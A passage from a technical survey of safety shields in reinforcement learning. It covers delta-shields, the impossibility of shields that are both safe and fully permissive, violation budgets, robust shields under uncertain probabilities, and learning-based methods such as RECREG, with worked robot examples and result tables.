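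Junges and colleagues also found that strategies with many allowed actions often confine the agent to a small part of the world, because a solver can freely allow actions in states that the agent never reaches. For the robot, a strategy that allows only "stay" at the dock can allow everything elsewhere, for a total of 9 of the 11 state-action pairs in the live states. A strategy that allows the whole operating envelope and everything in the unreachable (workshop, 2) allows only 8.

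For the robot, memoryless permissive strategies gain nothing from the threshold, however generous it is. If such a strategy allows one corridor trip, it allows the robot to repeat the trip forever, which brings the risk to 1. The method needs memory to allow only one or two trips.

### When small risks add up

Shields for probabilistic safety started with a simpler rule. Let m(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s, and let

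risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

be the probability if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen and colleagues introduced what later work calls delta-shields. A delta-shield allows action a in s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ m(s)

for a fixed δ between 0 and 1. The online shield for Snake applies the same rule within a limited horizon.

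The rule takes no account of earlier risks. Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states in a row. In the first two, the agent can choose a plain action that moves on safely or a risky one that ends in the bad state with probability 0.1. In the third, it has to take a 0.1 risk. The minimum risk is therefore 0.1 everywhere. In each of the first two states, the risky action raises it to

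0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action both times, since 0.5 · 0.19 is below 0.1. An agent that takes both reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271. If the threshold is 0.2, taking one risky action is acceptable but taking both is not. In a longer row with 20 optional risks before the compulsory one, the same shield would allow them all, and an agent that took them all would face a total risk of about 0.89.

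A smaller allowance per step doesn't solve this, because enough small risks still exceed any threshold.

### No shield can be safe and allow every safe policy

A shield with memory could count the risks taken so far. Heck and colleagues prove that even this isn't enough. They consider shields that receive the history and the agent's current choice, and either let the choice pass or change it. The choice may be a probability distribution over actions. They ask for two properties:

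- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy meets the threshold.
- Permissiveness: if a policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes it.

The classical shield has both when the threshold is 0, but for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

In the proof, a fair coin toss sends the agent to a left or right room. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent may take the fatal action in one room but not in both, since it enters each room only half the time.

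Suppose a shield has both properties, and consider an agent that would take the fatal action in either room. If the coin sends it left, the shield has two options:

1. It blocks the fatal action. Now consider another agent that takes the fatal action on the left and the safe one on the right. That agent's policy meets the threshold, but on the left it has the same history and makes the same choice, so the shield blocks it too. The shield isn't permissive.
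2. It allows the fatal action. Then it must block the fatal action on the right, or the first agent would die with probability 1. But this also blocks an agent that takes the safe action on the left and the fatal one on the right, which meets the threshold. Again the shield isn't permissive.

The same example works for thresholds above 0.5. For a smaller threshold p, the random step can lead to each room with probability p and otherwise to a safe exit.

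More memory wouldn't help, because the total risk depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, and the history of a single run doesn't include that.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the branches the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define two extremes. The optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behavior there. It adds up how much each choice along the run has increased the risk:

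incurred risk = Σ Pr(history up to step k) · [ risk(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ) ]

It allows choices as long as this sum is at most p − m(s₀), and otherwise allows only the safest actions. The sum includes the factor Pr(history up to step k) because a risk on an unlikely branch adds little to the total.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst ones, and allows risky actions only once this sum is large enough to bring the total probability of failure below the threshold.

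In the row of three states with a threshold of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the risky and the plain action in the first state. The total risk is then 0.145 if it continues as safely as possible and 0.2305 if it continues as dangerously as possible. The optimistic shield allows this choice, but the pessimistic shield doesn't.

In the two rooms, the optimistic shield allows both fatal actions, so an agent that takes both dies with probability 1. The pessimistic shield blocks both, although taking one would be acceptable. In general, the optimistic shield allows every safe policy but only ensures that the choices on the current run are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the agent meets the threshold but may block safe policies.

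Between the two are what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields. These are safe, and allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. One saturated shield for the two rooms allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third kind splits the risk. For any number x between 0 and 1, it allows the fatal action with probability up to x on the left and up to 1 − x on the right, which gives a total of at most

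0.5 · x + 0.5 · (1 − x) = 0.5

No saturated shield is best for every agent. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through recorded pairs of histories and choices, and allow each pair if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the threshold. The order matters, because an early addition can use up risk that a more valuable action would need later.

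The records can come from an earlier log (the offline version) or from the shielded agent itself (the online version). The online version must update the shield only between episodes. In the two-room example, a shield that updated during an episode would allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, because it hadn't yet allowed the one in the other room, and the agent would die either way.

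### How much the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem, with three agents and three thresholds for each. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid one preferred safe choices, and the third acted at random. Each cell below gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive delta-shield limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

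| Task and agent | Threshold | Classical | Additive delta | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Smaller drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
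| Smaller drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% | 0.027; 81% |

The additive delta-shield often either had no effect or restricted the agent as much as the classical shield. In the second and third rows, it allowed almost everything and exceeded the threshold. The optimistic shield was no better in these tests, and the pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one. The constructed shields used most of the permitted risk for the greedy agents and were usually the most permissive of the shields that met the threshold.

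The last row is an exception, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history exactly, so what the shield learns from one history seldom applies again. The memoryless version, which ignores the history, allowed more here, but it was no better than the classical shield in the corridor.

The constructed shields are practical for problems of this size. In most cases, 40,000 construction steps brought the offline version close to its best result. The online version answered between 700 and 1,800 queries per second, and the extra memory stayed below 500 MB. All the shields still require a full model with exact probabilities.

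### Giving the agent a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. They add a number y to the state, which later work calls the violation budget. It is the probability of breaking the specification that the agent may still spend from the current point on, and it starts at p. At each step, the agent picks an action a and also assigns a budget y(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield allows this if

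Σ P(s, a, s′) · y(s′) ≤ y

and y(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′

The first condition requires that the expected next budget not exceed the current one. The second requires that each next state's budget be at least the risk the agent can't avoid from that state. A violating state always has a budget of 1. The agent may also mix actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average over the mixture.

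Suppose the robot starts at the dock with a budget of 0.19 and makes a corridor trip. "Go" and "forward" have certain outcomes, so it can still have 0.19 when it reaches (workshop, 2). "Direct" then leads to a violation with probability 0.1 and home with probability 0.9. The largest budget the robot can have at home is 0.1, because

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19

A second corridor trip reduces the budget to 0, since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. From then on, every possible next state must also have a budget of 0, which rules out any state with an unavoidable risk, so only the actions of the operating envelope remain. The total probability of a violation is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, which equals the initial budget.

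The robot could use the same budget better. A corridor trip takes three steps, the same as the surely safe trip by "shortcut", "careful" and "back", so the risk saves no time. If the robot takes the shortcut and repeats "direct" until it is home, a trip averages about 2.1 steps and breaks the rule with probability 0.01. A budget of 0.19 covers 20 such trips. The shield permits both plans, and the learning algorithm has to find the better one.

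A budget can also rise. If the robot is in (workshop, 1) with a budget of 0.01 and chooses "direct", it can assign 0 to the dock and 0.1 to (workshop, 2). Its budget then rises to 0.1 after a failure, but the expected budget is still 0.01 because the failure had a probability of only 0.1.

The guarantee follows from averaging the budget over all possible runs. This average starts at p and, by the first condition, never increases. Runs that have already violated the rule have a budget of 1, and all others have a budget of at least 0. So the probability that a violation has occurred by any given step is at most the average budget, which is at most p. Since this bound holds at every step, it also holds for the whole run.

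Building the shield requires computing m. The usual method, value iteration, starts from zero and approaches m from below, so stopping early would underestimate the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, a variant that also provides an upper bound on m, and build the shield from that bound.

They also prove that if m is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the threshold, including those with memory. With upper bounds that converge to m, the reward converges to the same optimum, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. An optimal policy in the original MDP may need memory because rewards are discounted but violations aren't, and the budget supplies that memory.

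In experiments with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded agents met the threshold throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. The shielded agents learned somewhat more slowly than an unconstrained agent. The delay was largest in a task where the direct route to the goal was too risky and the agent had to find a bridge or a way around the lava. The largest task was a version of Pacman whose safety model had over 100,000 states without the coins.

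The guarantee of safety during training applies only to each episode separately, because the failure budget resets every episode. In Pacman, the threshold was 0.01 per episode, and the agent trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Training therefore took at least 500 episodes, over which the guarantee allows five or more expected collisions. If each collision destroyed a real robot, the designer would need one budget for the whole training period.

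### Why the budget doesn't contradict the theorem

*Robust Shielding*, a later paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, extends the budget to uncertain probabilities. They state that their shield allows every safe policy and only safe ones. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two results concern different kinds of shield.

In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and divides it before the coin toss. To take the fatal action only on the left, it assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. To take it only on the right, it does the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each room. It can't take the fatal action in both rooms, because the average budget would have to be 1.

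The proof of the theorem depends on two agents that have the same history and make the same choice on the left but differ on the right. The budget shield can treat them differently because they divided the budget differently beforehand, and that division supplies the missing information about the other room. Fixing the division in advance at x and 1 − x would give one of the saturated shields above.

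In this setting, "every safe policy is admissible" means that each safe policy has some division of the budget that the shield allows. One such division assigns each next state the policy's actual probability of a violation from there, but computing it requires knowing what the policy would do in every branch. A designer therefore can't put a budget shield in front of an arbitrary finished policy and expect it not to interfere whenever the policy is safe. The agent has to learn the divisions together with its actions, which makes the learning problem larger.

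*ProSh* (2025) uses the same idea without a model. It replaces m with a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy.

### A threshold for every episode

For some tasks, the designer wants a separate threshold for each episode. A delivery drone that fails one delivery, for example, can still attempt the next. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with deadlines, such as picking up a parcel within 20 steps, delivering it within the next 20 and returning to base within 20 more. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while completing the task with at least a required probability in every episode, including the first.

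The method doesn't need exact probabilities. The designer has to know which transitions are possible and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. The algorithm adds the remaining time to the product MDP and computes the distance d to completion, counting only these likely transitions. It assumes that each intended move reduces d by 1 and that each failure increases it by at most 1. With k steps left, the agent can then afford i failures if k − 2i ≥ d. If it heads straight for completion, it succeeds with probability at least

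Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to ⌊(k − d)/2⌋

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k steps. With ε = 0.1 and ten steps left, this is about 0.93 at distance 6, 0.74 at distance 8 and 0.35 at distance 9.

Before learning, the algorithm removes every action that could lead to a state where this bound is below the required probability. If no action remains, the agent moves directly toward completion. Otherwise, it uses Q-learning to choose among the remaining actions.

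In a simulation on an 8 × 8 grid, the drone also earned rewards for flying over certain cells. With a required probability of 0.7, it completed the delivery in 341,060 of 400,000 episodes, or about 85%. An agent that learned the delivery by ordinary Q-learning, with rewards only for completing it, succeeded in 36% of its training episodes. Aksaray and colleagues also varied the assumed ε, while the drone's moves always failed 10% of the time:

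| Assumed ε | Required probability | Episodes completed | Average reward in the last 5,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 54.1% | 205.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 83.9% | 193.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 141.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 99.0% | 130.6 |

A designer who overestimates the failure rate gets a more reliable drone but loses about a third of the reward.

The agent can complete the task with less than the required probability, although the method's theorem states that it meets this probability in each episode. Suppose the agent moves along a line, each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and the required probability is 0.7. The agent starts 8 cells from the goal with 10 steps left, where the bound is 0.74. At first, the algorithm makes it head for the goal. If no move has failed by the time it is 2 cells away with 4 steps left, the algorithm lets it choose freely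 again, because even a step away would leave a success probability of 0.729, which still meets the requirement. An agent that always uses this freedom to move away from the goal succeeds in only about 63% of episodes.

The proof assumes that episodes in which the agent never regains its freedom succeed with probability 0.7, but these include the unlucky episodes, which succeed less often. The lucky episodes would have to succeed more often to compensate, and the algorithm lets the agent give up that advantage. The delta-shield has the same flaw, because it also checks each action against a fixed standard and ignores the risk on other branches. A violation budget avoids the problem because any extra risk the agent assigns to an unlucky branch reduces the risk it can take on a lucky one.

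## What must be known beforehand and what can be learned

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and most of the threshold guarantees also assume exact probabilities. These guarantees are theorems about a model. They carry over to a real robot only if five premises hold:

- The formula captures the harm.
- The agent reads the labels correctly.
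- The model includes every transition that can occur.
- The agent knows its current state.
- The agent starts inside the winning region.

### How each premise can fail

The robot's rule limits its time away from the dock to protect the battery. If a heavy part drains the battery in two steps, the robot can follow the rule and still run out of charge in the corridor. A specification can also miss a harm. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, tested agents on the submarine game Seaquest with two rules. One covers oxygen and enemies. The other requires only that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so an agent that never picks one up can follow this second rule and still run out of oxygen. A designer can state the rule in terms of the quantity that matters, such as battery charge, and test the formula on example runs, but these checks cover only the harms that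 somebody has thought of.

Labels can also be wrong. If the docking sensor reports "dock" while the robot is in the corridor, the automaton resets its count to 0, and the shield treats a robot on its second step away as if it had just returned home. The rule only ever requires d to be true, so reporting "away" whenever the sensor is unsure can't hide a violation. But if any trip might end with an unsure reading, the shield can't guarantee a "dock" reading in time and has to keep the robot at home. The designer can instead model misreadings as random events and accept a threshold guarantee.

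If somebody shuts the door between the corridor and the dock, "back" leaves the robot in the corridor. If the model omits this transition, the shield will still let the robot take the shortcut, and the robot will break its rule on the last leg of the trip. The shield can detect the error when "away" follows "back", but by then the robot is already late. The designer has to include the possibility of a closed door beforehand, which makes the envelope smaller.

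The fourth premise fails if the robot can't tell two places apart. Suppose the shortcut sometimes ends in the corridor, the robot can't tell the corridor from the workshop, and an action meant for one place has no effect in the other. If the robot takes "back" in the workshop, it will be on its second step away with no sure way home. The remedy is to track every state the robot might be in and allow only actions that are safe from all of them. "Careful" is allowed here because it takes the robot from the workshop to the corridor, and leaves it in the corridor if it is already there. "Back" then gets it home in time. Goodall and Belardinelli note that guarantees are possible under partial observability if the designer knows the transition structure.

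Finally, somebody may switch on the shield when the robot is already in (workshop, 2), where no action is safe. A restart during a trip can cause a less obvious failure, because the automaton restarts its count at 1 even if the robot has been away for two steps. Starting the shield only at the dock avoids both problems.

### The first trial may be fatal

An agent can't safely find the possible transitions by itself, as the Heaven or Hell problem shows. In this problem, one of two untried actions is disastrous. An agent that picks the first action with probability q ends up in Hell with probability q if that action leads there, and with probability 1 − q if the other one does. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so no learning algorithm can keep the probability of Hell below 1/2 in both worlds.

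An action that the agent knows to be safe, such as "stay", helps only partly. The agent can survive by always choosing it, but then it learns nothing about the others. What a shield can guarantee from the first step therefore depends on what the designer already knows:

| Knowledge of the dynamics | Possible guarantee from the first step |
| --- | --- |
| none | none |
| the support of every action | sure satisfaction of a safety specification |
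| ranges that contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence | a limit on the probability of violation, with the same confidence |
| exact probabilities | a limit on the probability of violation |

### What sampling costs

To use a threshold, the designer needs at least an estimate of the robot's slip probability, which is the probability that "direct" fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate within 0.02 of the truth with 95% confidence takes

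ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 4,611.1

so 4,612 tries are enough. If the robot collects them by taking the shortcut and repeating "direct" until it is home, it will break its three-step rule about 42 times on average. If it goes through the corridor each time, it will break the rule about 461 times. Under the relaxed rule that allows three steps away, it could collect the same data safely. Otherwise the data have to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or supervised tests in which a person can carry the robot home.

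Hoeffding's inequality works for every probability but requires more tries than necessary when the probability is small. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, reaches the same accuracy with a little over 1,000 tries if about 10% of them fail.

No amount of sampling can prove that an event is impossible. If "back" has worked 1,000 times out of 1,000, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its failure probability still extends to about 0.37%. More data shrinks the interval but never reduces it to zero, so the support must come from another source or from an additional assumption.

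### Known and unknown states

Fu and Topcu give a learning algorithm that starts without any transition probabilities. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the probabilities accurately. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Build a product MDP from the known states and merge all unknown ones into a single state that counts as success.
2. Compute the policy with the best chance of success within T steps.
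3. Follow this policy until another state becomes known.

Success otherwise means reaching an accepting end component. As in R-MAX, optimism about unknown states makes the policy explore them unless it already has a good way to satisfy the formula. Fu and Topcu prove that at each stage the policy either is near-optimal or has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

T must be large enough that the optimal policy's chance of succeeding within T steps is within ε of its chance of ever succeeding. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then returns a policy whose chance of success is within 3ε of the optimum. The number of steps the algorithm needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. This number doesn't depend on the size of the automaton, whose transitions the agent doesn't have to learn.

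For this result, every estimated probability must be accurate to within ε/(N·T), where N is the number of states in the original MDP. If we replace the true probabilities with the estimates one time step at a time, each replacement changes the chance of success by at most N · ε/(N·T) = ε/T, because there are at most N possible next states. After T replacements, the total change is at most ε.

In an example with eight states, the algorithm took 274,968 steps for a target error of 0.01, 136,403 for 0.02 and 55,321 for 0.05. These numbers are too small to support the stated confidence, because Fu and Topcu's test for a known state uses the variance of each estimate where a confidence interval would use the standard deviation. This is why halving the target error only doubled the number of steps instead of quadrupling it. With the standard deviation, a target error of 0.01 would require over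 a billion tries of an action with two equally likely outcomes. The theorem still holds with the corrected test. The policies in the example were optimal or nearly so, which shows how well the algorithm can do in practice, but the step counts are not a guide to the number the worst-case bound requires.

The guarantee applies only to the final policy. During learning, the algorithm treats an unknown state as a success even if it is dangerous, and it can't finish until the agent has tried every action in every state. The robot would have to test "direct" and "careful" in the workshop over and over, however long it had been out. The algorithm also restarts the agent in a random state from time to time, for example when it seems stuck. This is easy in a simulator, but it may be impossible with a real robot that has fallen down the stairs.

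Fu and Topcu applied the algorithm to a robot that had to visit three places repeatedly and avoid obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of terrain. The learned policy was optimal after 155,089 steps. A designer could train the robot in simulation and use the policy afterwards, but couldn't guarantee that the robot would avoid the obstacles while it learned.

### Which requirements finite data can settle

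Fu and Topcu's algorithm needs T, or an upper bound on it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask what is possible without knowing either. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires an algorithm, for any ε and δ, to find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on the numbers of states and actions but not on the unknown probabilities.

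They prove that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. For example, "at the dock now and on the next step" is finitary. The robot's three-step rule would be finitary if it applied only to the first 1,000 steps, but it isn't as written because the robot can break it at any time.

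The proof uses pairs of MDPs like the following. In state g, one action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to q with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The second MDP is the same except that the two actions have swapped roles. The agent must eventually reach h, and it can do so with probability 1 by repeating the right action. But until it has left g at least once, it has no information about which action is right. The probability of leaving within N tries is

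1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a million tries and p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 0.1%. For any N the algorithm uses, a small enough p makes its choice little better than a coin toss.

The same pair of MDPs works for the safety specification "never reach q". Rare transitions matter because the agent has unlimited time, so an error that hardly changes the next thousand steps can completely change what eventually happens.

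This is consistent with Fu and Topcu's theorem, because their bound grows with T. If p = 10⁻⁹ in these MDPs, even the right action needs about 4.6 billion steps to succeed with probability 0.99, so T is very large. Yang and colleagues class Fu and Topcu's work among the methods that get guarantees by assuming more about the environment.

Knowing the support also resolves this example, because the agent then knows which action can lead to q. But support alone isn't enough for probabilities below 1. Suppose each action leaves g with probability p. On leaving, one action leads to h nine times in ten and to q otherwise, while the other leads to q nine times in ten and to h otherwise. Both actions have the same support, so the agent is again guessing until it leaves g. Křetínský and colleagues assume a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities, which prevents the problem by limiting how small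 p can be.

Many learning methods replace the formula with rewards that depend on extra parameters, such as a discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls these "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives. The best policy for the rewards becomes the best policy for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they can never reach.

### Shields for uncertain probabilities

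Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use data on the safety-relevant transitions, for instance from a simulator or earlier runs, to compute a range for each transition probability. These ranges define a robust MDP, in which every action has a set of possible distributions. An adversary chooses a distribution from the set at each step, and the shield must keep the probability of violation within the limit whatever the adversary chooses.

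The shield uses a violation budget, as in the previous section, but the expected next budget must not exceed the current one even for the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the data show that "direct" fails with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. The robot is in (workshop, 2) with a budget of 0.19. If it takes "direct", its budget y at home must satisfy

0.12 · 1 + 0.88 · y ≤ 0.19

so y can be at most about 0.08. That is too little for another corridor trip, which has a worst-case risk of 0.12. With the exact failure probability of 0.1, the same initial budget covered two corridor trips. For the better plan of taking the shortcut and repeating "direct", uncertainty reduces the number of trips from 20 to 14.

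By the soundness theorem, if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows meets the limit in the real MDP, both during and after learning. The guarantee has the same confidence level as the ranges, which was 95% in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. With a violation limit of 0.01, the total probability of a violation could then be almost 6%, because the theorem does not apply in the 5% of cases where misleading data produce wrong ranges. A designer with a strict limit should therefore also demand high confidence. Going from 95% to 99.9% only roughly doubles the number of samples in Hoeffding's bound.

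All the ranges have to be right at once. If there are 1,000 unknown transitions and the overall confidence must be 95%, each range needs a confidence of 99.995%. By Hoeffding's bound, this takes about 2.9 times as many samples as 95% confidence for each range.

The shield is also optimal for the robust MDP, up to any error in computing the unavoidable risk. For every policy that is safe against all the adversary's choices, the shield allows one that earns almost as much. If the shield uses a coarse model, the proof requires that the history in the coarse model determine the full history. This holds for Pacman's coins if every game starts with the same ones, because the remaining coins depend only on where Pacman has been. It doesn't hold for a randomly changing data buffer that the shield ignores, so the optimality theorem doesn't cover that case, though the soundness theorem does.

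As the ranges shrink, the reward lost relative to the best safe policy in the real MDP approaches zero. The proof mixes the best safe policy with a more cautious one, and the mixture needs less caution as the estimates improve.

The designer can supply the support, meaning the set of possible transitions, or it can be learned from data. To learn it, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least a known probability p_min. If an action has led to the same state in all N samples, the lower end of a 95% interval for that outcome's probability is 0.025^(1/N). Once this exceeds 1 − p_min, the interval leaves less than p_min for any other transition, so the assumption rules it out. With p_min = 0.01, this takes 368 samples. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure of "back" would take about 3.7 billion.

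They tested the method on six tasks:

| Task | States in the safety model | Permitted probability of violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming with a limit on fast transfers | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming with a random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs to avoid | 225 | 0.5 |
| Grid where a bomb requires medical help within 10 steps | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | 0.05 |
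| Pacman with unreliable moves | 4,624 | 0.5 |

The simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. At 20,000 samples per pair, even the smallest task, with 225 states and five actions, needs 22.5 million samples. The 4,624 states for Pacman do not include the coins, which can form up to 2²⁸ arrangements.

With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit, so there was no shield to test. Whenever a robust shield existed, the agents met the limit. With more samples, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities. Agents whose shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

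The comparison supports using ranges instead of point estimates, but it is a weak test of strict safety. Four of the six limits allow a violation half the time, and each evaluation had only 15 episodes. An agent that breaks its rule in 5% of episodes would still show no violations in 46% of such evaluations, so for the 0.01 limit the theorem is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

The implementation is also simpler than the theory. The program adds the same margin, as large as the current budget allows, to each next state's unavoidable risk, instead of letting the agent choose a separate budget for each one. This keeps the guarantee but can exclude the best division of the budget.

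### Estimating danger during learning

Other methods let the agent learn what is dangerous as it goes. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) compare this to learning to fly a helicopter. A novice lifts off slightly, lands again and gradually stays up longer, always making sure a safe landing is possible. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and a local view of what is safe. It explores within a "safe padding", a set of states and actions it expects to be safe, and enlarges this set as it becomes more confident.

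A separate reward teaches the agent its temporal-logic task. The agent earns it by visiting accepting sets of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and after earning it for one set, must visit the others before it can earn it for that set again. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that learning converges and that the final policy satisfies the task with maximal probability, but these guarantees are asymptotic. Safety during learning depends on whether the agent's initial knowledge and local observations are good enough. The approach suits a helicopter that can hover close to the ground, but it can't help when even the smallest first step is irreversible.

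*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. At each step, the agent receives a safety margin that is positive if the current safety condition holds and negative if it is violated. For each state and action, the agent learns the expected value of the lowest margin over the rest of the run. It then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose expected lowest margin is above a limit, usually 0.

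The estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the product MDP is finite and the learning rates are suitable. Early in training, however, the safety estimates can still be wrong and permit dangerous actions. The agent also explores with an epsilon-greedy version of its policy.

In a random environment, unlike a deterministic one, even perfect estimates don't guarantee safety. Suppose the robot in (workshop, 2) has a lowest margin of 1 if "direct" gets it home and −1 if it breaks the rule. The expected lowest margin is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8, so a fully trained robot would still classify "direct" as safe. Manganaris and colleagues say the final policy will avoid all violations if possible, but this doesn't follow from a limit on an expected value.

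The method works much better than two earlier ones on continuous control tasks. After 5 million training steps, a simulated point robot reached its goal without entering a forbidden region in 100% of test episodes, a quadcopter in 95% and a four-legged robot in 85%. The better of the earlier methods achieved 3.8%, 15% and 8.8%. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the prediction of the lowest margin with a discounted sum of violations, the success rate on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulated cabinet and deployed it successfully on a real arm. The real arm therefore didn't have to explore, but the simulation had to match the cabinet's geometry.

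RECREG trains two policies at once, one for the task and a backup that minimizes the probability of a violation. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action only if the total risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below an allowance εₜ. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli describe three ways to compute the risk:

| Mode | How it obtains the risk | When the guarantee applies |
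| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | from known transition probabilities | from the first step |
| Model-based | from estimated transition probabilities | with high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Model-free | from a learned table of risks | in the limit of unlimited training |

The two learning modes also assume a known horizon H within which any excessive risk shows up. For example, a car too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a few seconds. Like Fu and Topcu's T, H excludes dangers that take arbitrarily long to appear, such as those in the proof by Yang and colleagues.

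In model-based mode, the number of tries needed for each state and action is of the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A|·|S|/δ)

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk. For 100 states, four actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900 million tries, up to a constant factor. The agent has to make them before the guarantee applies, and they include the dangerous actions.

RECREG's first theorem isn't quite true as stated. It says that the total probability of a violation is at most ε if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε, but the sum of the initial risk and the allowances can exceed ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the shield uses Goodall and Belardinelli's suggested allowances, the second of which is about 0.0152. If the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.095 and the second offers an optional risk of 0.015, with no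 danger afterwards, the shield allows the optional risk. The total is then 0.095 + 0.905 · 0.015, or about 0.109. A designer can fix this by requiring that the initial risk plus all the allowances be at most ε.

When the probabilities are known, RECREG's simple allowances can work better in practice than a violation budget. Goodall and Belardinelli compared its exact mode with the budget shield from the previous section:

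| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return; safety | Budget shield: return; safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.933; 0.978 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 19.0; 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.966; 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. Each method fell slightly below the required safety in one task, by no more than the variation between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the budget shield's larger set of choices, which grows quickly with the number of actions and next states.

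In the main tests of the learning modes, RECREG met the required safety in almost all the small tasks. These measurements cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how many violations the agents committed before reaching that level of safety.
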